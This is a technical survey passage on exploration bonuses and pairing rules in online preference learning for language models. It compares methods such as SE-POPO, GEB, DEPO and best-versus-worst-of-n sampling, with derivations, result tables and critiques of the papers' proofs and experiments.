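A fixed partner becomes less useful as the policy improves, because it eventually loses nearly every comparison. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, addresses this by changing both the bonus and the partner.

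Its bonus is the policy's estimated chance of beating the partner,

G(π) = E[σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))],

with y from π and y′ from the partner. The corresponding regret compares win rates: it is the optimal policy's chance of beating the partner minus the learner's own. This avoids the conversion from win rates to rewards that caused the exponential.

But a high win rate against a weak partner is weak evidence of high reward, so the partner has to improve. Suppose for simplicity that all of a policy's responses have the same reward, that the best policy's reward is 8, and that each stage of training finds a policy whose win rate against the current partner is within 0.05 of the best policy's. That policy becomes the partner in the next stage.

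| Stage | Partner's reward | Best policy's win rate | Win rate the learner achieves | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.97% | at least 94.97% | at least 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 99.4% | at least 94.4% | at least 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 90.4% | at least 85.4% | at least 7.5 |

Measuring a win rate to within a standard error of 0.05 takes at most 100 labels, whatever the reward gap. If the partner's reward stayed at 0, the learner could guarantee a reward of 7.5 only by getting within about 0.0002 of the best win rate. Measuring a single win rate that precisely takes around 10,000 labels, and that number grows exponentially with the reward range. If the partner improves, only the number of stages grows, roughly in proportion to the range. Chen and colleagues prove that the total number of labels is polynomial in the reward range.

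The stages also keep the partner separate from the current policy. The partner is fixed within a stage, so it remains a test of any new responses the optimistic policy produces.

Practical training runs often avoid the weak-partner problem without any of this, by sampling both responses from the latest policy. The two responses are then about equally good on average, however far training has progressed. But such a run loses the contrast between the optimistic policy and something more familiar.

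### An objection to bonuses based on the best achievable value

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that the theory behind these bonuses does not produce optimism. Its argument starts from the optimistic objective without a calibration policy, where V(r) is the average of β·log Z(x) and so depends on the absolute level of the rewards. The learner can increase V(r) by shifting all the rewards without changing the policy, so the bonus has no effect on what the model writes.

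This objection does not apply to VPO, because Cen and colleagues introduced the calibration policy to rule out such shifts. The paper acknowledges that the losses used in practice by XPO, SELM and VPO do encourage exploration, and it includes them as special cases of its own framework. Under the usual KL penalty, the objection therefore shows that the derivation is incomplete, but it does not undermine the losses used in training.

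The argument has more force for other penalties on distance from the starting model. If the penalty averages over the starting model's responses instead of the policy's (forward KL), the uncalibrated bonus turns into

E_ref[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

This is largest when π equals π_ref, so it pulls the policy back to the starting model. The paper proves that a wide family of penalties has the same defect. In experiments with one such penalty, based on Hellinger distance, adding the uncalibrated bonus reduced the win rate by 1.2 points for a Mistral model and 2.9 points for a Llama model.

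The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) fixes this by making the reward inside the bonus also depend on the starting model's probabilities. The designer chooses this dependence so that the bonus raises a response's probability less, or lowers it more, as the starting model's probability of that response rises. Under the KL penalty, the three versions in the experiments use −π, 1/π or arctanh(1 − π) to reward low values of π(y|x) on the starting model's responses. XPO's −log π also satisfies the condition on this dependence.

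This definition of optimism depends little on what the labels have shown. In principle it refers to all the policies that have supplied responses so far, but the paper uses the starting model instead in its derivations. A string of random characters then counts as unexplored even after a thousand labels have shown that it is bad, so the DPO part of the loss has to keep the policy from writing it. The theorem for GEB establishes the condition on the push, a much weaker result than a limit on the number of labels.

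### Adding error bars back

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the bonus depend on which comparisons the judge has already labelled. Its algorithm, DEPO, adds an error bar to the estimated reward gap in SE-POPO's bonus:

G(π) = E[σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) + c·‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹})].

As in earlier sections, z is the difference between the pair's features and Σ summarizes the past pairs. The features are averages of a frozen model's last-layer activations over the response, projected to 512 dimensions. If the features recorded only which of several kinds a pair belongs to, the score would be 1/√(λ + n) after n labeled pairs of that kind. COPO, a 2025 method, uses a count-based bonus of this type.

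The paper proves that DEPO's total regret in win rate grows like √T. Its second bound, presented as an improvement for tasks with diverse data, is no better than the first apart from constants and logarithms. This bound assumes that the average of z zᵀ is at least some number ν in every direction, and it replaces d√T in the exploration term with √(dT/ν). Because the paper also assumes that feature differences have length at most 1, ν cannot exceed 1/d. The two expressions are equal at ν = 1/d, and the new one is larger for any smaller ν. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the weight vector, which SE-POPO was designed to avoid.

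The practical version departs from the definition in two ways. To avoid sampling from the policy during each update, it evaluates the bonus only on the partner's recorded responses, as

σ(β·log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + error bar).

The definition subtracts the partner's implied reward, but this formula adds it. As printed, the term makes the policy more likely to repeat the partner's responses, which is the opposite of what XPO does. The plus sign may be a misprint.

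The error bar also has almost no effect on training at the recommended setting. The practical version rescales error bars so that a typical one is about 0.02, and a shift of that size inside the logistic function changes the gradient by at most 2%. When the implied reward is already positive, a larger error bar shrinks the gradient instead of increasing it.

The table compares the methods. XPO has two rows because its experiments did not use the sampling rule in its main algorithm.

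| Method | What the bonus rewards | First response | Second response | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, main algorithm | Low log-probability of the starting model's responses | Optimistic policy | Starting model | Shortfall of order 1/√T, exponential in the reward range |
| XPO, as tested | Low log-probability of the collected responses | Current policy | Current policy | Main theorem does not apply |
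| VPO | Low log-probability of a calibration policy's responses | Current policy | Current policy | Regret of order √T for linear rewards, exponential in 1/β |
| SE-POPO | High chance of beating the partner | Optimistic policy | Partner upgraded in stages | Label count polynomial in the reward range |
| GEB | Low probability of the starting model's responses | Current policy | Current policy | Condition on the bonus only |
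| DEPO | High chance of beating the partner, plus an error bar | Current policy | Recent policy, refreshed at intervals | Regret in win rate of order √T |

### How much the bonus improves language models

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, XPO had a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the baseline. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it had 27.2%, compared with 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so neither gain is clearly more than noise.

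The partner cannot explain the gain either, since both methods drew both responses from the current policy. Even the bonus was very weak, with a weight of 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Early in training, the DPO loss effectively weights a response's log-probability by about 0.05 (half of β). If the code averages both terms in the same way, the bonus was about 5,000 times weaker than that in the first round.

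Cen and colleagues tested VPO by training a small PaLM 2 model to summarize posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. VPO beat online DPO in direct comparisons, by a wider margin at α = 0.1 than at 0.01, but its win rate fluctuated more during training. Both methods sampled from the current policy, so VPO's bonus probably caused the differences.

Their second language-model experiment found practically no difference between VPO and iterative DPO. They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT for three rounds with PairRM, a small ranking model, as the judge. VPO finished at 22.15% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, and iterative DPO at 22.19%. The DPO figures came from the SELM paper, so the two methods were not run side by side.

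The GEB experiments tested several bonuses in the same three-round procedure, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on held-out prompts, all under the KL penalty.

| Bonus | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
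| GEB, weakest of three versions | 79.7% | 74.3% |
| GEB, strongest of three versions | 81.0% | 75.0% |

GEB improved both models by 1.2 to 2.6 points, while each of the three older bonuses helped one model and hurt the other. But on AlpacaEval 2, the version of GEB that was strongest for Llama scored 24.9%, below plain DPO's 25.7%. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth the size of the main loss. A term at the lower end of that range seems unlikely to matter much, although its share of the gradient might be larger than its share of the loss.

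GEB had a larger effect on problems chosen to be hard to explore. The researchers started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using an answer-checking program as the judge. Averaged over three benchmarks, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded on 56.9% of problems with DPO and on 61.9% to 62.8% with the GEB versions.

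This is the best evidence for a bonus, since the gain appears where exploration should matter. But every training pair contained one correct answer, which sampling must already have found. The bonus may have helped mainly by keeping the model's answers varied, which improves a score based on sixteen attempts.

DEPO's main comparison also uses the same starting model, judge and sampling rule for all methods. It trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with labels from a reward model. The last column comes from a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, where test cases determine which program is better.

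| Bonus | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out training-type prompts | Medium coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are larger than the reported margins of 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the partner didn't cause them, since every method used the same sampling rule. DEPO's pairs also covered the feature space more evenly than the other methods' pairs. The changes to the loss therefore contributed to the gains, but the error bars probably did not. The paper tests three positive sizes for the error bar but reports no run without it. With a tenth of the default α, DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 72.2%, slightly below DPO's, and its average reward was much lower (−3.89 against −2.36). A bonus that weak should give nearly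 the same result as no bonus.

The same paper also tests a different partner while keeping DEPO's bonus. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave an average reward of 0.21 and a win rate of 92.5% on AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds. Pairing the previous round's policy with the starting model gave a reward of −2.63 and a win rate of 91.7%. The paper suggests that comparisons with the starting model are too easy, as SE-POPO's theory would predict. However, the first response in that run also came from an older policy, so the weaker partner may explain only part of the difference.

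## Pairing the best with the worst of n samples

Developers can also leave the training loss unchanged and get two different responses from variations on the current policy that take little compute. Dong and colleagues do this because the uncertainty that an exact explorer maximizes has no formula outside the linear case. They keep only the explorer's main idea, that the second policy should differ as much as possible from the first while its KL divergence from the first stays moderate.

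### Cheap variations on the current policy

The easiest thing to vary is the sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Sampling at temperature τ raises these probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 88% and 12%. Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2. But temperature affects every uncertain token alike, even where earlier labels have already settled which choice is better. A higher temperature also produces more mistakes, and labeling a familiar kind of mistake adds little information.

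Anthropic took the two responses from different checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. For example, one might be saved after the first pass over the training prompts and the other after the second. The two policies then differ in whatever the second pass changed, so the labels test whether that change was an improvement. This resembles comparing w with w + δu in the dueling-bandit algorithm of Yue and Joachims, except that training determines the direction u. If the model has stopped exploring some kind of response during training, both checkpoints will rarely produce it.

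A third option is best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The partner can be an ordinary sample from the same policy. To see how far best-of-n moves from that policy, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by about n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n responses gives

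KL(best-of-n, π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.2 at n = 8. Ranking the responses in reverse gives the same bound for the worst of n.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, so the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 8 the true divergence is 0.67.

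For long responses, the real divergence is unlikely to be far below the bound, although Dong and colleagues expect it to be. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. At n = 8 that is 112δ, which is negligible when every complete response has a tiny probability.

The ratio also limits how much best-of-n can explore, because it never exceeds n. Best-of-8 makes any response at most eight times as likely. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a good kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and the optimal policy writes it 69% of the time. Best-of-8 sampling from the starting model would return it at most 0.08% of the time, even if the reward model already ranked it first.

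### The RLHF Workflow recipe

Dong and colleagues replace the ordinary sample with the worst of n. They start from a version of Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned themselves, and their reward model also has 8 billion parameters. Each of the three rounds goes as follows.

1. Train the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1. Training continues from the previous round's model, but the original starting model remains the reference policy. (In the first round there are no pairs yet, so the policy is the starting model.)
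2. For each of 20,000 prompts, sample half of the n responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
3. Score all the responses with the reward model.
4. Record the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Drop the pair if the two are identical.

The recipe sets n = 8, although the description of the data mentions 16 responses per prompt. Ranking n responses with a reward model takes only n scores, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from each score. A model that compares two responses directly would have been more accurate on reasoning tasks, but ranking n responses with it takes far more comparisons.

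The table gives the results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Only AlpacaEval 2 corrects for response length. The scores are from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0% was the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the paper's comparison, so they are now useful mainly for comparing the runs with each other.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 5.6% |
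| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Iterative DPO, best against worst | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| The same with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| The same with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3% |

Iterative training scored 8.8 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the two runs differed in much more than the pairing. The offline baseline trained once on a fixed dataset, while the iterative run trained over three rounds on fresh responses from the model itself. No run paired two random samples from the current policy, or the best response with an ordinary one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the worst-of-n response contributed to the gain.

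The choice of reward model made a larger difference. Replacing the reward model of Dong and colleagues with UltraRM-13B lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.6 points, more than the gain from going online. UltraRM favours long responses more strongly, with an average correlation of 0.19 between score and length, compared with 0.06 for the model it replaced.

Pairing the best sample with the worst amplifies such a bias. If scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of eight samples are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.13 for two random samples. With a correlation of 0.19 between score and length, the winner would be longer than the loser by about 0.54 standard deviations of length instead of 0.21. The length penalty counteracts this. It cut the average response length on Arena-Hard from 656 to 382.

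### A large reward gap is not the same as uncertainty

Dong and colleagues describe the best-versus-worst rule as choosing both policies to maximize their difference, measured by uncertainty, and state that it has the same theoretical guarantee as the explorer of Xiong and colleagues. A rule that maximized uncertainty over all plausible policies would have such a guarantee, as the earlier symmetric algorithms show. But ranking by a reward model maximizes the estimated reward gap, θ̂·z, while the explorer's guarantee depends on the uncertainty score ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

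A pair's estimated gap and its score are only weakly related. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a pair with an estimated gap of G has a score of at least G/‖θ̂‖_Σ. Apart from the λ term, the denominator is the square root of the summed squared gaps of all past pairs. After 10,000 pairs with gaps similar to G, the inequality guarantees a score of only about 0.01, which is roughly what a pair would score if it repeated a difference present in all 10,000.

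The proof fails in another place too. The explorer's search narrows as the error bars shrink, because a policy qualifies only if its error bar is at least β times its divergence from the greedy policy. At β = 0.1, the worst-of-8 policy is sure to qualify while its error bar is at least 0.12. Later in training, its error bar may be too small for it to qualify, but the rule keeps sampling from it because n is fixed at 8.

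The theorem also assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no comparison is more lopsided than 73% to 27%. Best-versus-worst selection favors lopsided comparisons, and whether this helps depends on how widely the rewards vary. If the rewards of the policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the reward model ranks them correctly, the mean gap between the best and worst of eight responses is 2.85s.

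The quantity gap²·p(1−p) is the Fisher information in a label about the scale of the reward, which is the factor by which all the estimated reward differences might be too large or too small. At the mean gap, it is 0.42 for s = 1 and 0.014 for s = 3. The table averages over all the gaps because they vary from prompt to prompt, and the smaller ones contribute most when s is large.

| s | Best against worst of 8 | Two random samples |
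|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

A label on the best and worst samples is two or three times as informative about the scale as a label on a random pair when rewards vary little. But when rewards vary a lot, the judge's choice between the best and worst is nearly certain in advance, and a random pair is more informative, by a factor of about five at s = 3.

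These figures concern only the scale of the reward. Even at s = 1, the rule can do badly on the reward's other unknowns, such as how much the judge values one feature relative to another. Suppose responses vary independently in detail and informality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model has learned a weight of 1 for detail and 0 for informality, so it ranks responses by detail alone. If these weights are roughly right, a label on the best and worst of eight carries 0.38 units of information about the weight on detail, compared with 0.20 for a random pair, but only 0.13 units about the weight on informality, compared with 0.36 for a random pair.

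The ranking ignores informality, so the best and worst samples differ in it no more than a random pair does, while their large difference in detail makes the outcome predictable. If few earlier labels covered informality, an explorer would look for pairs that differ in it. Under the best-versus-worst rule, each label is only about a third as informative about informality as a label from random sampling.

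The rule also means that the judge rarely sees responses that the reward model considers average. A response with the median score is the best or worst of eight only if the seven others all score higher or all score lower, which happens one time in 64. If the judge received two of the eight at random, it would see that response one time in four. So if the reward model wrongly rates an unusual but excellent answer as mediocre, the judge will rarely get the chance to correct the error.

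### When one model both ranks and labels

The discussion so far assumes that a separate judge labels the selected pair. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the reward model that ranks the responses also labels the pair, so the label follows from scores the learner already has.

A label from the reward model adds no knowledge about human preferences. If the reward model overrates flattery, every pair it selects and labels will repeat the error, and more rounds will not reveal it. The pairs are still useful for training, because they teach the policy to follow the reward model's judgments where it doesn't yet do so. Fresh samples can also contain responses that the policy could not write before, and the reward model can score these higher. This explores which responses the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what people prefer.

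Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by sending the judge a random pair and using the best-versus-worst pair only to train the policy. The table above supports this division for rewards that vary widely.

In mathematics, a program can also check solutions, which supplies information that the policy and any reward model might lack. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, label solutions by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark. The comparison can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

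### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace et al., 2024) uses the best and worst of N responses to train a reward model instead of a policy. It first trains a base preference model on human comparisons. For each new prompt, the language model then generates N responses, and the base model selects the pair whose winner it predicts most confidently. That prediction becomes the label, without any human check. Finally, the method trains a new reward model on equal parts human-labelled and self-labelled pairs.

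They give a theorem about the accuracy of these labels, assuming that the base model's predicted win probabilities are off by at most ε. As N grows, the selected pair approaches the one with the highest predicted win probability, and the true probability that the predicted winner beats the loser is then at least 1 − 2ε. The bound loses one ε because the most lopsided pair's predicted probability can be ε below its true value, and another because the selected pair's true probability can be ε below its predicted value.

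This also assumes that every prompt has some pair of responses with a true win probability of 1, which is impossible under Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards. If rewards can differ by at most 3, for example, the guarantee becomes 95% − 2ε.

The theorem shows that the labels are likely to be right, but not that they are informative. A pair is safe to label automatically when its outcome is nearly certain, and a human label on such a pair would add very little information. Pace and colleagues found that discarding the least confident pairs improved their results. They contrast this with an earlier study in which discarding low-confidence human labels made reward models worse, and suggest that low-confidence pairs may still be useful if people label them, as the Fisher information would predict.

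The experiments nevertheless show gains. For summarizing Reddit posts, Pace and colleagues trained 11-billion-parameter reward models on half of the human comparisons plus self-labelled pairs selected in different ways. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. They also used each model to pick the best of 64 summaries, and used a separate preference model to compare that summary with an ordinary sample.

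| Added pairs | Accuracy | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 and a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labels without new human input can improve a reward model, which Pace and colleagues attribute to the source of the responses. The human comparisons covered summaries that the current policy would hardly ever write, while the self-labelled pairs came from the policy itself. Training on these pairs extends what the base model learned from people to the responses the reward model will have to score. The base model also compared two responses directly, which made it more accurate than a model that scores them one at a time, and the new model could gain some of this extra accuracy.

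The gain was similar to or greater than the gain from adding the other half of the human data. Self-labelling still relied on human comparisons to train the base model, and West-of-N helped less when that model was weaker. The extra human labels were also for old responses. Human labels on fresh responses from the current policy, which online RLHF collects, would have been harder to match.

Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure after updating the policy. The new reward models picked better summaries out of 64, although their accuracy gains on the old human comparisons shrank.

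### How far apart the two responses should be

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the extremes of several hundred responses made worse training pairs than the extremes of a few. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the best and worst of n responses, as scored by a reward model. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

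To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions on the reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairs for each of four models, for a total of 84 policies. The table shows a follow-up run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt.

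| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should be two standard deviations below the mean. Replacing the minimum raised the score by 7 to 11 points, which is fairly strong evidence against using it. The evidence for two standard deviations in particular is much weaker. With the maximum as the chosen response, rejecting a response at the mean worked almost as well, and Xie and colleagues warned that a new random seed alone can change such scores by 3 to 4 points.

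Pairs with a small gap did worst. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy has trouble telling two very good responses apart, and the training loss for such pairs barely fell.

They attribute the failure of the minimum to saturation. Under a normal distribution, the gap between the extremes grows roughly as 2s·√(2·log n). They insert this gap into the DPO loss, log σ(gap), which flattens when the gap is large, so the training signal fades. But the DPO loss uses the reward gap implied by the *policy*, not the reward model's scores. At the start of training, the implied gap is zero for every pair, so an extreme pair has the same weight as any other. Saturation can occur only later, if the policy learns to separate extreme pairs quickly. The loss curves fit this later saturation, since the pairs of maximum and minimum reached the lowest training loss.

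A normal distribution doesn't fit the results very well either. It would put the lowest of 60 responses about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, close to the recommended position, yet best-versus-worst training with 60 responses scored only 43.0%. Perhaps the lowest-scoring responses are often garbled or cut off, and so score much lower than a normal distribution would predict. A policy can learn to avoid such text without learning what makes a good answer better.

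Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five samples from a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is further evidence that the rejected response's exact position isn't critical. Scores improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

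The gain from sampling more responses may not justify the extra compute. With 400 responses per prompt, pairing the best with a response two standard deviations below the mean scored 49.1%. Pairing the best and worst of only five scored 45.2% in the same paper and 48.2% in an earlier paper that used the same starting model.

The failure of extreme pairs has little bearing on n = 8, because the worst of eight normally distributed rewards lies on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range that worked.

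### The quality of the chosen response

The best and worst responses in a pair don't contribute equally. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a large reward model, and changed one response in the pair at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 42,000 prompts and averaged each result over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.

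When the worst response was always rejected, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%. So the chosen response mattered much more than the rejected one, but pairing the best with the worst still gave the highest score, as it did on a second, smaller dataset.

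Changing one response in a pair also changes the reward gap, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Scores rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap roughly constant, but by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when they kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is proportional to

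π_ref(y|x)·(π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

Replacing bad rejected responses with even worse ones hardly changes the trained policy. The replacement changes π_l mostly among responses that π_w almost never produces, where the ratio π_w/π_l is close to zero either way. The rejected responses matter more when they resemble the chosen ones, because the ratio then approaches 1 and DPO has little to learn from.

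Pan and colleagues also tested DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses sampled from the current policy during training. They show that for small β this is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO scored 37.6% in this test and fine-tuning scored 35.8%.

These results are less encouraging for a policy that has to learn from its own samples. Pan and colleagues could draw their best responses from several other models, but a policy that generates its own pairs can improve the chosen response only by sampling more. Going from 8 to 64 samples from a normal distribution raises the expected maximum from 1.4 to about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and takes eight times the sampling compute.

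The small effect of the rejected response may also be specific to training a policy. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well for DPO as pairing it with the worst. When Pace and colleagues trained reward models, pairing the best with the worst did better than pairing it with a random response, by 3 points of accuracy and 3.4 points of win rate. One likely reason is that an imperfect model labeled their pairs, and it makes more mistakes when the partner is random. A reward model must also score poor responses correctly, while a policy only has to avoid writing them.

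## How the pairing shapes the preference data and what DPO learns from it

A pairing rule determines which responses the judge sees and which other responses each one is compared with. Sometimes this affects only how many labels DPO needs, but it can also change the policy that DPO would reach even with unlimited labels. A problem with four possible responses is small enough to calculate both effects.

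### Four responses and five pairing rules

The starting model writes the four responses with probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.1. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy π* writes them with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.15. Response 4, which has the highest reward, is about 15 times as common under π* as under the starting model.

The table compares five pairing rules. Three sample from π*, which a real learner would have to approximate with its greedy policy. The average reward gap excludes pairs of identical responses. The last two columns give the number of labels needed to reduce the expected shortfall to 0.01, with and without labeling identical pairs.

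| Source of the pair | Pairs with response 4 | Average reward gap | Labels needed | Labels needed, identical pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from π_ref | 2% | 0.58 | 9,570 | 4,270 |
| Best and worst of 8 from π_ref | 8% | 0.69 | 2,980 | 2,810 |
| One from π*, one from π_ref | 16% | 0.75 | 1,660 | 1,350 |
| Two samples from π* | 27% | 0.55 | 1,330 | 930 |
| Best and worst of 8 from π* | 72% | 0.90 | 1,510 | 1,510 |

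The label counts come from an approximation that holds when the errors are small. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, prove that the curvature of J at the optimal policy is −V/β, where V is the covariance matrix, under π*, of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear reward, this gradient is the feature vector. After n labels, the covariance of the estimation errors is about M⁻¹/n, where M is the average Fisher information per label. Together these give

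expected shortfall ≈ trace(V·M⁻¹) / (2βn).

The trace measures how well the pairs cover the optimal policy π*, and a smaller trace means better coverage. It is small if the pairs give precise estimates of the reward gaps between responses that π* often generates. Errors about responses that π* almost never generates barely affect it.

Learning from pairs sampled from the starting model alone takes about seven times as many labels as learning from pairs sampled from π*. Pairing the best with the worst of eight responses from the starting model removes most of this disadvantage, because response 4 appears four times as often and few pairs contain two identical responses. But response 4 is then almost always paired with response 1. The judge practically never compares responses 3 and 4, so the learner has to infer the small gap of 0.1 between them from how each does against response 1.

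The last row shows why the frequency of the best response is a poor measure of coverage. When each pair is the best and worst of eight samples from π*, response 4 appears in 72% of the pairs, yet the learner needs more labels than with two random samples. These pairs are more lopsided, and response 3, which π* writes most often, appears in only 29% of them, compared with 63% under random sampling.

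### When the pairing changes only the speed

With unlimited labels, all five rules in the table lead DPO to the same policy. The DPO loss is then a weighted average, over pairs, of how badly the policy's implied win probability fits the true one. Under Bradley–Terry, π* fits every pair perfectly, so it minimizes every term in the average regardless of the weights.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a similar result for methods that train a policy to maximize its win rate against a fixed opponent. Under Bradley–Terry, the policy that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. Without that assumption, the choice of opponent can change the optimal policy.

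Bradley–Terry requires much more than the absence of cycles. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The model then requires A to beat C about 78% of the time.

Even if the model is correct, every important response has to appear in some pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss does not constrain how a policy divides probability among responses outside the data. Suppose response 4 never appeared in the example, and the policy had a separate parameter for each response. Gradient descent would leave the parameter for response 4 where it started, and the trained policy would write response 4 only 1.5% of the time instead of 15%. More labels on the other three responses would not help.

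### When the pairing changes the answer

Kim and colleagues also explain that a gradient step raises a response's probability if its actual win rate against its partners in the data is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the actual rate is lower. Training therefore settles where the two rates are equal for every response. Under Bradley–Terry, the same set of rewards makes them equal regardless of the partners. If preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, different partners can lead to different rewards.

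When annotators disagree, their combined preferences generally do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if each annotator's preferences do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
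| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the sampler draws both responses from one distribution, DPO's implied rewards rank responses by their average win rate against that distribution (the Borda count). Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%, while response 2 beats response 3 in only 52.0%. Sampling response 3 more often therefore raises response 1's average win rate relative to response 2's.

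Shirali and colleagues keep responses 1 and 2 equally common and raise the share of response 3 from 2% to 4%. DPO's ranking of responses 1 and 2 reverses at about 3.7%, although response 2 has the highest average reward throughout. DPO can fail to rank response 2 first because a label records only which response won. Type B's preference for response 2 over response 3, a gap of 5 points, therefore has hardly more effect than a gap of 3 would.

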